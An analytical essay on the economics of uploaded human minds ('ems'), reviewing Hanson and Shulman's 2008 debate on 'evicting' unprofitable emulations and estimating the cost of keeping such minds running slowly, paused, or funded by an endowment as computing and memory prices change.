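# Slowing Down Uploaded Minds That Cannot Earn Their Upkeep, Instead of Deleting Them

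## How an uploaded mind could fail to pay for itself, and the proposal to slow it down

An uploaded mind, also called an "emulation" or "em", is a working model of one particular human brain that runs on a computer. It would need processors, memory, energy and space for as long as it lived, and someone would have to pay for them. In an economy where minds are about as easy to copy as files, a great many might earn too little to cover these costs. One response is for the owner of the hardware to delete the mind and rent the space to another that can pay. Another is to run the mind more slowly, at about the speed of human thought or below, so that it costs less and goes on living.

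Nobody has uploaded a human being or come close to it. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) found in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that no method has yet recorded individual spikes from more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once. According to the report's short summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), faithful models of brains with under a million neurons could arrive within the decade, but a human brain has about a million times as many neurons as a fruit fly's. After a rush of online demonstrations that used a new wiring map of the male fly, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault wrote in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) that "we have not uploaded flies".

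Zanichelli and colleagues give "emulation" a stricter meaning than "imitation". An emulation is a model that reproduces the brain's internal causes and effects, at some chosen level of detail, so that it behaves like the original for the same reasons. They contrast this with a language model trained on somebody's diary, which could copy her style and opinions but would most likely make up a childhood memory if asked about one the diary leaves out. An emulation would have the memory, or would report that it was missing.

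In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), the economist Robin Hanson compared making an uploaded mind to porting a program from one machine to another. Researchers would learn how each small unit of a brain (a synapse, a cell, or a cluster of cells) responds to its neighbours. They would then take one brain apart, record the state and connections of every unit, and simulate the whole brain on a computer. They wouldn't need to know how the brain thinks, just as a programmer who understands the language can port software without understanding how the software works.

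An uploaded mind has an adjustable speed, which is the amount of subjective time (time as the mind lives it) that passes per unit of time on an outside clock. Human speed is 1, so a mind at speed 1,000 lives 1,000 days in one outside day. A mind's upkeep is the cost, per outside day or year, of the processing, memory, energy and space it uses. Running faster raises upkeep. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* reports Hanson's reasoning that a mind running twice as fast needs about twice the computing power but about the same memory, so slowing down saves less and less once memory makes up most of the upkeep.

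An uploaded person can also be copied, and most of the problems start with copying. Writing the state of one brain model into new hardware creates a second mind that is identical at first, but the two diverge as their experiences differ.

### How copying drives pay down

Hanson gives the example of a contract lawyer who is indifferent to having more of herself around. Somebody offers to pay for a copy. The original would keep her job, her spouse and the painting on her wall, and the copy would start from scratch. She may well agree if she thinks the copy would find its life worth living, which depends on whether a contract lawyer's pay, plus interest on whatever the copy starts with, covers some minimum standard of living. If pay is well above that minimum, the copy can even start in debt. A lender can advance the price of a new brain and body, and the copy can work off the loan and still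 be glad to exist.

As long as pay stays above that minimum, one more copy is worth making. A new copy already knows the trade, so growth doesn't have to wait for childhood, as human population growth does. The number of lawyers can grow as fast as factories can make hardware and lenders can supply the money, and each new lawyer lowers the price of legal work a little further.

Hanson's argument holds even if only a few uploaded minds go along with this, as long as those few are too many to conspire to keep wages up. The other lawyers may find the idea repellent, but they will still lose their jobs, even though there will be more lawyers working than ever before, a large share of them copies of one woman.

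Wages could stop falling if no capable mind thought another copy worth making at the current wage. Hanson expected wages to fall below this limit. Lenders would look for the minds most willing to work for little, and the copies would inherit that willingness almost perfectly, so within a few rounds of copying they would make up most of the population. The firmer limit is subsistence, the point where a further cut in living standards would reduce a mind's output by more than it saves. Subsistence wages cover the hardware and very little else. Hanson told The Jim Rutt Show that human wages have been roughly at subsistence for most of history.

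Writing at Econlib (2016), Bryan Caplan criticizes Hanson's forecasts and quotes him as saying that poor ems need not suffer hunger, pain, sickness or exhaustion. They do spend a large part of their time working, however, and a mind whose pay just covers its hardware has no savings to fall back on if its pay drops.

In a 2008 guest post, reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), Carl Shulman explained why that day would come soon. Teaching a new programming language to each of a million copies of the same programmer would be wasteful when one can learn it and then be copied. Minds that earn only enough to subsist can't spare thousands of hours for study, so an investor pays for one mind to study, probably at very high speed, then copies the graduate and collects the interest. These copies underbid their untrained peers and replace them. Shulman thought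 quite modest changes in the market would set off wave after wave of such replacements.

He gives the example of a Google server farm full of Alices, millions of programmers who all derive from one person and specialise in one language. When a new language comes into use, other minds, the Bobs, specialise in it and offer the same service for less.

A mind can stop earning its upkeep without getting worse at its job if a somewhat more productive mind arrives. Suppose the hardware to run one mind at working speed rents for $10 a day, and each copy of Alice produces one unit of work a day. Copies of Alice multiply until a unit sells for $10. Then Bob arrives and produces 1.25 units a day on the same hardware, so he is worth copying at any rent up to $12.50. If hardware is scarce, copies of Bob bid the rent up to $12.50 while Alice still earns $10. If factories can supply more hardware at the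 old rent, copies of Bob multiply until a unit sells for $8, and Alice earns $8 against a rent of $10. In both cases she covers 80 percent of her upkeep, which makes her a marginal mind, one whose earnings don't cover its upkeep at working speed.

An uploaded mind could end up in her position in other ways. Hanson thought that uploaded minds might reach some limit of capacity after a few hundred or a few thousand subjective years, and go mad or simply learn less well. Investors would then prefer to restart from a younger backup. He also described copies made as a gamble on a venture that might pay off hugely but most likely fails, and then the copy runs out of money.

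In Shulman's account, uploaded minds with capital can invest it like anyone else and live on the returns. Hanson thought that a person who uploaded, declined to make copies and held a diversified portfolio could become "effectively immortal". The minds at risk are those with only their labour to sell. Most would be in that position, because those who paid for the scan, the training and the hardware can choose among many candidates, and so take most of the profit from a very productive mind.

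How far this would happen depends on three conditions that could fail. First, lenders must be free to lend and minds must be free to copy. Hanson expected many voters to want restrictions or an outright ban, though he doubted that a ban in one country would cause more than a delay. Second, copies must compete with one another. Hanson noted that some families of copies might centralise the decision about how many to make, to control prices. A family that managed this could keep its pay above subsistence. Third, human minds must still be worth hiring. Hanson assumed that nobody had yet built human-level artificial intelligence at a competitive price, and he wrote that the era of uploads would end once somebody did. The failure of this third condition would not help Alice, because a cheaper artificial worker would push her out of work just as a Bob does.

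### "Eviction": the exchange of 2008

In his 1994 article, well before the debate with Shulman, Hanson wrote that a copy that runs out of money gets "evicted" from its brain and body. Some people, he wrote, would regard this as death and refuse the risk. Others would think it not much worse than forgetting a party after drinking too much, because "they" would lose only what had happened since the last copy. He expected evolution to favour the second group.

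Hanson returned to the subject in November 2008 on the blog *Overcoming Bias*, during a long debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky about how suddenly machine intelligence might take off. His post described firms competing to sell emulated workers, which he called "bots". Hanson suggested the word "ems" in the comments, and Yudkowsky adopted it. Many of the comments were about slavery, so Hanson added a passage from an earlier article of his. It said that, depending on local politics, cheap minds might be illegal, or slaves, or free minds who rent their bodies and face "eviction" for nonpayment, or free minds in debt who face "repossession". He preferred that the minds be free, but said his economic conclusions didn't depend much on which case was more common.

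In his reply of 23 November, Shulman put "evicting" in quotation marks in the title and treated it as killing. He wrote that the great majority of the population in Hanson's scenario is poor and reasonably expects its income to fall below subsistence before long, at which point it will die. These ems face "very probably being legally killed for inability to pay debts". The Alices know that Google is about to evict them, which Shulman called "the genocide of a tightly knit group of millions". They might resist by using politics or violence to get capital, and they would have many potential allies, since most other ems could foresee the same fate for themselves.

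Shulman's conclusion is about power, though the word "genocide" makes it easy to read as a moral protest. Numbers, ability and access to weapons often matter more in a conflict than legal title does. So the owners of capital, including biological humans, would probably lose their property unless they had some reliable way to make whole lineages submit to being killed. But somebody could use the same control over a population of ems to build a "singleton", a single power with no rival in the world. On Shulman's account, then, Hanson's market, with its many evictions, could be stable only if the tools for world domination were available in it.

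Hanson answered the next day in a post titled "When Life Is Cheap, Death Is Cheap". He argued that hunters had thought farming immoral and farmers had thought the same of industry, but the groups that adopted each new way of life won so decisively that the rest converted or gave way. Ems would not need to be pathologically obedient, he said, because people with an ordinary range of personalities, living in poor cultures, have accepted genocide, mass slavery, the starvation of the poor and the killing of old people who could no longer work. Most of those cultures were not totalitarian, and cultures have found many ways to help people accept death when their time comes. Our culture doesn't share these attitudes, he wrote, because "being rich we can afford luxurious attitudes".

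This historical argument is weaker than it looks, because most of the items on the list are things a society tolerated when they happened to other people. It is hard to know what the slaves and the unproductive elderly thought of their treatment. A closer parallel to Alice is a person who accepts her own scheduled death, and Hanson gave no specific example of one.

His practical argument is more interesting because it brings in slowing down. He argues that people who lend bodies to ems would foresee the trouble Shulman described and try to prevent it. Where ems weren't slaves, lenders might have to guarantee whatever minimum retirement an em demanded before it agreed to the loan, "perhaps immortality in some cheap slow-speed virtual reality". He then takes most of this back by adding that em cultures that could do without such guarantees, and had only rare revolts, should have "a substantial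 competitive advantage".

He then listed ways of doing without them. Owners could build tracking devices into bodies to find and disable the ones due for repossession. They could bring in new versions gradually, so that rebels would have no common date to organise around, and avoid housing together copies that would become obsolete at about the same time. They could train one clan of copies in several trades, so that the clan would survive if one trade disappeared. They could choose minds with no record of revolt, and test them in simulated revolts first. Or they could arrange for other copies of the same mind to own the hardware and switch it off. Hanson didn't know which of these would work best but was willing to bet that something would.

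Shulman agreed in the comments that such methods could work, and said his point had been that the scenario implied powerful means of control. Hanson replied that lenders already repossess cars and employers already check work histories, and that neither practice has produced a totalitarian regime. They didn't settle this. In a later paper, *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman argued that evolutionary pressures would favour groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for one another, which suggests that some of the Alices might not resist deletion after all.

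Shulman and Hanson also discussed in the comments whether the scenario was bad. Shulman suggested that largely selfish humans would probably want to avoid it if they could strike a deal among themselves. Hanson answered that if possible people could join the deal, they would "prefer a chance at a short life over no life at all". (The researcher Stuart Armstrong, who would rather have better lives than more lives, objects to mass copying on this point.) Shulman pointed out that people who don't exist yet can't be parties to a bargain. Hanson replied that no ems exist today, and that anyone now alive who can save some capital would gain enormously from letting the number of ems grow without restraint.

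Hanson said in that thread that ems could adopt a policy of making only copies they were sure could live long and safe lives, but neither he nor the other participant pursued the idea. A mind that followed this policy would never need evicting, but it would tend to lose out to minds that copied themselves more freely. The rest of the discussion is about those minds.

### Slow retirement after 2008

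In Hanson's 2008 post, slow virtual retirement is a term in a loan contract, which the em demands and the lender grants to get the em's signature. By 2016 he sounded more positive about it, and the passage that Caplan quotes at Econlib says that ems could be assured of "a comfortable indefinite retirement" once they stopped being competitive. That they could have this doesn't mean the market would provide it. Hanson has also forecast that moral attitudes will adjust to deletion, so in his account lenders may find it convenient to offer retirement, but he never says they have a duty to.

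Holden Karnofsky described a more hopeful version of the idea in a 2021 essay on what he called "digital people", who he assumed would be conscious and have human rights. A person could make a temporary copy for one task, and the copy could then "retire to a nice virtual life, while running very slowly (and cheaply)". Knowing this, some people might feel comfortable copying themselves for short jobs when they would otherwise refuse. Because retirement is planned from the start, the original mind can budget for it before the copy exists. Alice, by contrast, expected to go on working, and nobody set money aside.

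In Karnofsky's next, less reassuring example, a digital person could copy herself hundreds of times to try different approaches to a problem, then keep only the most successful version and make many copies of it. He doesn't say what happens to the others. Presumably they retire to a slower speed too, but then "keep only" is an odd phrase, and supporting several hundred retirees would add noticeably to the cost of solving one problem.

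In Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, published the same year as Hanson's first article, uploaded people called Copies have to buy their computing time. Even the richest think more slowly than flesh-and-blood people, and the poor, who can afford less processing, fall even further behind the outside world. They slow down because they are poor, not because anyone in the novel slows them out of kindness. But Egan saw that a mind that can't pay the full price of computing could run slowly instead of being deleted, and that this might be rather lonely.

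None of these versions specifies human speed. Hanson wrote "slow-speed", Karnofsky "very slowly", and Egan's Copies never reach human speed. It is unclear who first suggested that a mind which can't pay for its working speed should run at about the pace of an ordinary human life. The suggestion is not in Shulman's post, Hanson's answer, or the comments that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint with them. Their book leaves out what other readers wrote under the original posts, and one of those readers may have had the idea first. MinibearRex's *[SEQ RERUN] "Evicting" brain emulations* (2012), which reran Shulman's post on the forum LessWrong four years later, drew no comments. Several people may well have had the idea independently, since it is simple.

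### The proposal and the options it competes with

Under the proposal, when an uploaded mind's earnings no longer cover its upkeep at working speed, whoever controls the hardware slows the mind to a speed of about 1 or below and keeps it running from its current state instead of erasing that state.

Human speed, or speed 1, is a convenient reference point, and it suits a mind with biological friends or relatives because they can hold a conversation. How much processing the slowdown saves depends on how fast the mind ran before. A mind that worked at speed 1,000 lived nearly three years in each outside day. At speed 1 it lives one day and uses about a thousandth of the processing. A mind that already worked at speed 1 would have to run slower than human speed to save any.

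The table sets slowing beside the alternatives. Speed 0.01 stands in for "far below human speed".

| Option | The mind's current state | What the mind lives through in the next outside year | What someone still has to pay for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Gone | Nothing | Nothing |
| Deletion with an older copy kept | Gone, but an earlier state is in storage | Nothing, unless someone starts the older copy, which remembers nothing later than its own making | Storage |
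| Pausing | Complete, in storage | Nothing, unless someone restarts it | Storage |
| Running far below human speed | Complete and running | Less than four days | Memory and a little processing |
| Running at human speed | Complete and running | One year | Memory, and processing at speed 1 |

The second row corresponds to Hanson's drunken party. Whether it counts as death or as forgetting depends on how old the stored copy is and on what one thinks a person is. Pausing a mind loses nothing at the time and is probably cheaper than running it at any speed, but a paused mind depends entirely on someone later deciding to restart it. Running a mind very slowly is close to pausing it in practice. At a millionth of human speed, a mind lives through about half a minute a year.

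There are millions of Alices, and the proposal as it stands covers all of them. Slowing a million Alices from speed 1,000 to speed 1 leaves them using as much processing as a thousand working Alices, which may be tolerable, but it does not reduce the memory they need. Someone who thought the Alices were close enough to being one person could keep one and delete the rest at a tiny fraction of the cost, but would have to justify this to the Alices being deleted.

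Slowing Alice down can't make her solvent. Hanson noted that wages in his scenario are paid per product, and a mind at half speed produces half as much. In the example above, Alice earned $8 a day against an upkeep of $10. At half speed she earns $4, and her upkeep falls to $5 if all of it is processing, so she is still a fifth short. If part of it is memory, which costs the same at any speed, she is short by more than a fifth. Unless she finds a job that pays for something other than output, she has to live on savings, charity, or a promise that somebody made earlier. A mind at subsistence has no savings. In Hanson's version, the lender made the promise before the copy existed and priced it into the loan, and this added cost gives an advantage to lenders who promise nothing.

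## How much slowing a mind down saves

What slowing Alice down is worth to whoever pays for her depends on how her upkeep divides between processing, which rises and falls with her speed, and memory, which doesn't. Roughly:

upkeep = (price of processing × speed) + price of memory

Here, the price of processing is the cost of running the mind at human speed for a day, and the price of memory is the cost of holding its state for a day. Most of the energy and cooling costs are part of the price of processing.

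The "base speed" is the speed at which a mind's processing costs as much as its memory. As a fraction of human speed, it equals the price of memory divided by the price of processing at human speed. A mind at base speed costs twice as much as storage alone, so slowing it further can save at most half of its remaining cost.

In the model, slowing a mind down lowers its cost per outside year but raises its cost per subjective day. A subjective day takes the same amount of processing at any speed, but a slower mind must pay for memory over more outside time to live through it. A mind with fixed savings, no interest and constant prices would therefore get the most subjective time by running fast until the money ran out. Slowing suits a mind with a small steady income, or one with a reason to last longer in outside time, such as the prospect of cheaper hardware.

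### The 2015 estimate of base speed

While finishing a book in 2015, Hanson wanted to know how slow the slowest ems would run. He asked Katja Grace of AI Impacts for rough estimates of how much a human brain stores and computes, which could then be priced at the going rate for hardware.

AI Impacts' *Information storage in the brain* estimates that a human brain stores 10 to 100 terabytes. At the 2015 disk price of about $30 a terabyte, AI Impacts' *Cost of human-level information storage* puts the cost at $300 to $3,000 per brain, or 0.7 to 7 cents an hour if the disks last five years. AI Impacts' *Costs of human-level hardware* estimates that the computation requires 10¹³·⁵ to 10²⁵ arithmetic operations per second, which would have cost from $2 an hour to $700 billion an hour.

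In *The Ghosts Of Em*, a post on his blog *Overcoming Bias*, Hanson gave a plausible range for base speed of 10⁻¹⁴ to 10⁻⁶ of human speed, with a middle estimate of 10⁻¹⁰, or one ten-billionth. Dividing the lowest storage cost by the highest computation cost gives the bottom of the range. The middle estimate looks like the midpoint of the range on a logarithmic scale, not a separate finding. The top is harder to reproduce, because the highest storage cost and the lowest computation cost give a base speed of about one thirtieth of human speed, tens of thousands of times higher than 10⁻⁶. Neither Hanson's post nor Grace's explains the difference.

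In the same post Hanson guessed that a typical em would work at speed 1,000, and that cost stays proportional to speed up to about 1,000,000. He had explained in an earlier post on Overcoming Bias that a brain does many things in parallel, with cells that signal far more slowly than electronic circuits, so electronics can run much faster before it reaches any limit. Above about a million, each further 1 percent of speed adds more than 1 percent to the cost, and he put the maximum speed at perhaps a billion. The summary of Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) makes a more cautious claim about low speeds, that cost stays proportional down to about a millionth of human speed, the top of the 2015 range for base speed.

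The computation estimate is by far the least certain input. It spans a factor of about 300 billion, compared with a factor of ten for storage, mainly because nobody knows how much biological detail a faithful emulation has to include. Zanichelli and colleagues list specific proteins, glial cells and the chemicals that modulate neurons among the features whose importance is still poorly understood. A model that had to track proteins would need vastly more processing than one that tracked only spikes.

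AI Impacts also tried a different measure, traversed edges per second (TEPS), which is how fast a machine can follow the links of a large network. *The cost of TEPS* argues that this measure is more accurate because information transfer in the brain is easier to measure than computation, and communication is probably a bottleneck at that scale. On this measure, running a brain at human speed cost $4,700 to $170,000 an hour, and storing its contents cost between a twenty-millionth and a seventy-thousandth as much. That puts base speed between 500 and 140,000 times higher than Hanson's middle estimate.

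Newer evidence favours the higher figures. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) describe simulating a generic brain, built from scans rather than uploaded from a particular person, with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on a supercomputer in Shenzhen. The messages that carry its spikes average 357 bytes. They calculate that packets this small would use only about 4.4 percent of a network link's capacity, so their software bundles them. Communication seems to be a large part of the work, and 10⁻¹⁰ is probably too low.

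The storage estimate may also be too low, and a higher one would raise base speed too. The estimate uses a rule of thumb of one byte per synapse, but AI Impacts' own synapse count would give 180 to 320 terabytes under that rule. Scientific American's *New Estimate Boosts the Human Brain's Memory Capacity 10-Fold* reports Salk Institute research suggesting about 1,000 terabytes.

Finally, Grace and Hanson had to assume that the ratio between the two prices would hold for decades. By AI Impacts' figures, processing became ten times cheaper about every 4 years and disk storage about every 4.6 years. Forty more years at those rates would raise base speed about twentyfold, a small change compared with the other uncertainties. A reader on Overcoming Bias objected that the balance between processing and memory in real machines had been shifting steadily. The reply was that his graph showed working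 memory, not disks, that even there the ratio had been fairly constant for sixty years, and that a drifting ratio only makes the future base speed harder to estimate. Another reader thought that a guess with a millionfold margin of error was closer to philosophy than to economics. That is a fair criticism of the base speed estimate, but the saving at human speed hardly depends on the exact base speed.

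### From working speed to a pause

Suppose Alice works at speed 1,000 and her upkeep is $10 a day, or about $3,650 a year. The table uses the cost model with Hanson's middle estimate of base speed. The results are arithmetic, not findings by Hanson or Grace.

| How Alice runs | Speed | Share of her working upkeep | Cost per outside year |
|---|---|---|---|
| At work | 1,000 | 1 | $3,650 |
| At human speed | 1 | 1/1,000 | $3.65 |
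| At base speed | 10⁻¹⁰ | 2 × 10⁻¹³ | Under a billionth of a dollar |
| Paused | 0 | 10⁻¹³ | Half of that |

The first step, slowing a mind to human speed, removes 99.9 percent of the bill and leaves $3.65. Slowing it further can save at most that $3.65. If base speed were really 10⁻⁵, a hundred thousand times higher than assumed, the cost at human speed would change by less than a cent.

Slowing a single mind below human speed is hardly worth the trouble, but it might be worth it for a million Alices. Together they cost $3.65 million a year at human speed and less than a tenth of a cent a year at base speed.

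Pausing Alice would halve the cost of running her at base speed, but both costs are tiny. One dollar would keep her at base speed for 1.4 billion years, or paused for 2.7 billion. Any fixed cost would be far larger, such as storing a second copy in case the first decays, or paying a clerk to keep track of who Alice is and who may restart her. So cost gives little reason to choose between pausing a mind and running it as slowly as possible. The choice has to depend on other things, though a mind at base speed lives through only about three milliseconds a year.

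### Where the saving is smaller

The table assumes that Alice gives up processors when she slows down, but she might not. In an Overcoming Bias post about video games, Hanson distinguished two ways for an em to change speed. A brain inside a robot body runs the same processors faster or slower, while a brain on a server moves to more or fewer processors. Only the second way frees hardware for somebody else. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects ems to spend about as much on renting hardware as on energy and cooling, so if Alice kept her processors and only ran them slower, she would still pay about $5 of her $10 a day. Her bill can get close to a cent only if she gives up processors and another customer wants them.

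Not every em would work at speed 1,000. Hanson expected ems who often talk to humans to run at about human speed, and ems who operate machinery to match the pace of the machine. Working speeds in *The Age of Em* go down to about a thousandth of human speed, and for a mind that slow, retiring to human speed would multiply the processing bill by a thousand. An em who spent her career among humans is the most likely to have human friends, but retiring to human speed would save her nothing because she already runs at about that speed. To cut her processing by 99.9 percent, she would have to experience only about nine hours per calendar year.

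The most serious doubt is about the kind of memory AI Impacts priced. It used the price of disks, which are cheap but slow, while a running mind may need its state in fast memory next to the processors, where a terabyte costs far more. Zanichelli and colleagues name memory capacity and the links between processors as the main hardware bottlenecks for simulating mammalian brains, ahead of processing power. In a review of brain computation, Open Philanthropy likewise warns that a machine with enough processing power would also need enough memory and the ability to read it fast enough.

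The Shenzhen simulation gives some idea of the amounts. It ran on 18,432 nodes, each with 64 gigabytes of very fast memory and 512 gigabytes of ordinary working memory. Together they had more than 10,000 terabytes, a hundred times the top of AI Impacts' storage estimate, though the simulation may not have used it all. Feng and colleagues' program also saves memory by recomputing synapses from a fixed rule whenever it needs them, instead of storing them. An upload like Alice presumably couldn't do this, because her synapses hold what she has learned, and no short rule would regenerate them.

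How much the price of fast memory matters depends on what processing costs. If, for illustration, fast memory costs a thousand times as much per terabyte as disk, base speed under Hanson's middle estimate rises from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁷, and human speed still costs a thousandth of working speed. But AI Impacts' lowest figure for computation is $2 an hour at human speed, and its highest for storage is 7 cents an hour on disk, or $70 in fast memory at the same thousandfold difference. At those prices, Alice costs $2,070 an hour at work and $72 at human speed. Slowing down cuts her upkeep to about a twenty-ninth, not a thousandth. Pausing her on disk costs about a thousandth of what human speed does, which would be a strong financial reason to pause her.

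A mind run slowly enough doesn't need fast memory, because it can run from disk. At 10⁻¹⁰ of human speed, one subjective millisecond takes about 116 days, and a disk that reads ten megabytes a second could read all 100 terabytes of Alice in that time. The need for fast memory is a problem for minds at around human speed, which is how fast the proposal would run her.

### Taking turns on one fast machine

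Slowed minds could get around this problem by sharing a machine. Instead of giving a thousand retired minds a thousand slow machines, each with its own fast memory, the owner could keep them all on disk and use one machine that runs a mind at speed 1,000. The machine loads the first mind, runs it for 86 seconds, in which the mind lives one day, then saves it and loads the next. A thousand such turns take one outside day, so each mind still lives a day per day on average, but only one at a time needs fast memory.

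At the unfavourable prices above, the machine costs $2,070 an hour, or $2.07 for each of the thousand minds. Disk storage adds 7 cents per mind, for a total of $2.14, whereas continuous running would cost $72. This brings the saving back to nearly a thousandfold.

Sharing hardware adds the cost of loading and saving minds. Hanson warned that moving between brain hardware "could have substantial switching costs", but *The Age of Em* estimates that ems could afford to save an archive copy every five subjective minutes. If a save costs no more than running the mind for five subjective minutes, saving once per subjective day adds at most about a third of a percent to the cost of running it.

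Swapping minds also takes time. Each node of the Shenzhen machine has network links that carry 1.6 terabits a second. Together, the nodes could in principle load 100 terabytes in about 30 milliseconds, and a thousand terabytes in about 300. Few storage systems could supply data nearly that fast, so these are minimum times. If saving one mind and loading the next took a minute, the machine would spend about 40 percent of its time swapping. If each turn lasted a subjective week, about ten minutes by an outside clock, the loss would fall to 9 percent. Or the owner could install enough fast memory for two minds and swap one while the other runs. At the prices above, the extra memory would add 7 cents an hour to each mind's share, provided each swap fits inside a turn.

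Sharing can't provide company at human speed. A mind that lives its day in 86 seconds and then waits on disk until tomorrow can write letters to its biological relatives, but it can't converse with them. To do that, it has to stay in fast memory for the whole conversation, and at the unfavourable prices an evening with the family would cost as much as several days of ordinary retirement.

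## Whether falling computing costs make upkeep affordable

Running Alice at human speed costs only $3.65 a year, but the cost continues for as long as she lives, and she no longer earns enough to pay it. If computing keeps getting cheaper, each year of her life will cost less than the one before, and a modest sum set aside when she retires could pay for all of them.

Suppose a year of her upkeep costs C today, the price falls at a steady rate d, and savings earn a steady return r. A year of upkeep that lies t years ahead will cost C·e^(−dt). To have that money ready in time, somebody has to put away C·e^(−(r+d)t) now. Adding up these amounts over all future years gives

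endowment = yearly cost today ÷ (rate of return + rate of price decline)

Both rates are continuous and after inflation. If prices halve every two years, d is about 0.35. With a return of 5 percent, the endowment is 1 ÷ 0.40, or about 2.5 years of upkeep at human speed. A day at speed 1,000 costs as much as 2.7 years at human speed, so Alice could fund the endowment with what she spends on about 22 hours of upkeep while working at that speed, a little over $9. If prices never fall, she needs 20 years of upkeep at human speed, which costs $73, or as much as about a week at speed 1,000.

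On The Jim Rutt Show, Hanson guessed that a typical em would work for about a month of outside time before it had to retire. Over a career that short, Alice would have to save about 3 percent of her working upkeep in the first case and about 24 percent in the second. A mind near subsistence might be able to save 3 percent but almost certainly not 24 percent, so in the second case somebody else would have to provide most of the money.

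The table applies the formula to other rates. Each entry is the number of years of human-speed upkeep to set aside.

| Price of upkeep | Savings return 5% | Savings return 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Halves every 1.7 years | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Halves every 2 years | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| Halves every 4 years | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| Falls 3% a year | 12.5 | 25 |
| Stays constant | 20 | 100 |
| Rises 3% a year | 50 | No sum is enough |

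The return on savings hardly matters when computing prices fall fast, but it matters a great deal otherwise. If prices stay constant and savings return 1 percent, Alice needs savings equal to 100 years of upkeep, or 37 days of upkeep at speed 1,000. That amount is more than her upkeep cost over her entire career.

Computing prices don't have to fall forever for the endowment to stay small. If they halve every two years for ten years and then stop falling, the endowment at a 5 percent return rises from 2.5 years of upkeep to 2.9. If they stop falling after five years, it rises to 4.9. So the argument depends mostly on the first decade of retirement. It also depends on how much of the upkeep is computing. If a tenth of the bill goes on things that never get cheaper, such as floor space or a clerk's time, that tenth needs an endowment of 20 times its yearly cost, and the total comes to 4.3 years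 of upkeep even if computing prices keep halving.

### Processors, and the memory shortage of 2026

Processors have kept fairly close to the two-year rate. The research organisation Epoch AI divided the performance of all the AI chips sold in each quarter by what buyers paid for them, in constant dollars. From 2023 to 2025, a dollar bought about 49 percent more performance each year, doubling every 1.7 years (90 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 2.3). In an analysis of a wider range of hardware, it estimated doubling times of 2.1 years for graphics processors used in machine learning and 2.5 years for general ones.

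Performance per dollar was nearly flat until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to a new generation of Nvidia chips. An endowment can survive a flat year or two if later gains make up for it. A bigger worry is that Epoch counted the peak performance on each chip's specification sheet, and it warns that a real workload can get much less, partly because of limits on memory and on the links between chips. Memory on these chips has improved more slowly, doubling about every four years. An emulation that spends most of its time waiting for memory would be closer to the third row of the table than to the second.

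Memory became much more expensive in 2026. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year* reports figures from Counterpoint Research, a market analysis firm. The average price of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, reached $1.90 per gigabit in the third quarter, where it had once been 20 to 30 cents. The contract price of one common 16-gigabit chip rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026. DRAM revenue rose 369 percent in a year while shipments rose about 4 percent, so most of the increase came from higher prices. AI Impacts had assumed in 2015 that processing and memory would keep getting cheaper at similar rates, which can't have held in 2026 unless processor prices also rose fivefold.

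In the worst case, a mind's whole upkeep is rented fast memory, and the rent follows the price of that 16-gigabit chip. Such a mind, with 2.5 years of upkeep in the bank in October 2025, would have run out of money in about eleven months. The cautious 20-year endowment would have lasted longer, but by September 2026 it would have covered only 3.3 years of upkeep at the new price. That would sustain the mind forever only if prices started halving every two years again within about twelve months.

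Falling computing costs probably won't make upkeep affordable. TechRadar's article reports that suppliers expect tight supply into 2028 and beyond. Han (2026), in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, cites industry sources who expect supply from the leading manufacturers to shrink by 30 to 50 percent over the next two to three quarters. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) reports a forecast by the market researcher TrendForce that DRAM prices will keep rising through 2027, though by less each quarter. Compounded, the forecast increases would put prices at the end of 2027 between 8 and 31 percent above those at the end of 2026.

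Shortages do end, though. Counterpoint put the previous peak, in 2018, at about $1 per gigabit for server modules, and by October 2025 the 16-gigabit chip cost about 54 cents per gigabit. The two measures aren't quite comparable, and one shortage is weak evidence about the next fifty years. But the formula assumes a smooth decline, and a mind that runs out of money when prices are high can't benefit when they fall later.

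A mind that owned its memory chips in October 2025 would not have needed to buy more until those wore out. It could also have sold some at a large profit and run more slowly on the rest. An endowment is therefore probably safer if it includes hardware as well as money. Sharing a fast machine among a thousand minds helps too, because even a fivefold rise in the price of memory then adds little to each mind's bill.

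### Waiting in storage

A mind whose money runs short can also pause and wait. Its savings earn interest in outside time, whatever speed it runs at. At 5 percent a year, the savings of a mind running at 1,000 times human speed grow by only 0.005 percent in a subjective year. For a mind running at a hundredth of human speed, a subjective year takes a century of outside time, during which any money it doesn't spend grows about 130-fold.

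Suppose Alice has half the endowment she needs. If she pauses while her savings earn a 5 percent return and computing prices halve every two years, her savings double relative to her upkeep in about 21 months, and she can then resume at human speed for good. If prices stay constant, the wait is 14 years, though she feels no delay in either case. The figures leave out the cost of storing her while she waits, which has to be small for the plan to work, and assume that somebody remembers to restart her.

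Librarians and archivists already face a version of this problem. *The Economics of Long-Term Digital Storage* (Rosenthal et al., 2012) compares three ways to pay for keeping data and finds drawbacks in each: renting storage, making the data earn money, and depositing an endowment along with the data. Customers who rent can lose all their data through one unexpected price increase or a temporary shortage of cash. A service that depends on income from the data has no reason to keep it once it stops earning. An endowment fails if the people who set its size were too optimistic about storage prices or interest rates.

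They simulated keeping a unit of data for a century, moving it from one storage medium to the next, to see how large an endowment it would need. They modelled interest rates on twenty years of inflation-protected US Treasury bonds. When storage prices fell 25 percent a year, the gap between almost certain failure and almost certain survival was only about 10 percent of the endowment. When prices fell more slowly, the required sum was much larger and harder to predict. They also added price spikes that doubled the cost of new media for a year. The spikes did little harm when prices were otherwise falling fast but a lot when they were falling slowly, especially if a spike came just as the old media needed replacing. They warned that they hadn't checked these prototypes against real data. Still, the simple formula behaves similarly, since the entries in the table change slowly near the top and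 very quickly near the bottom.

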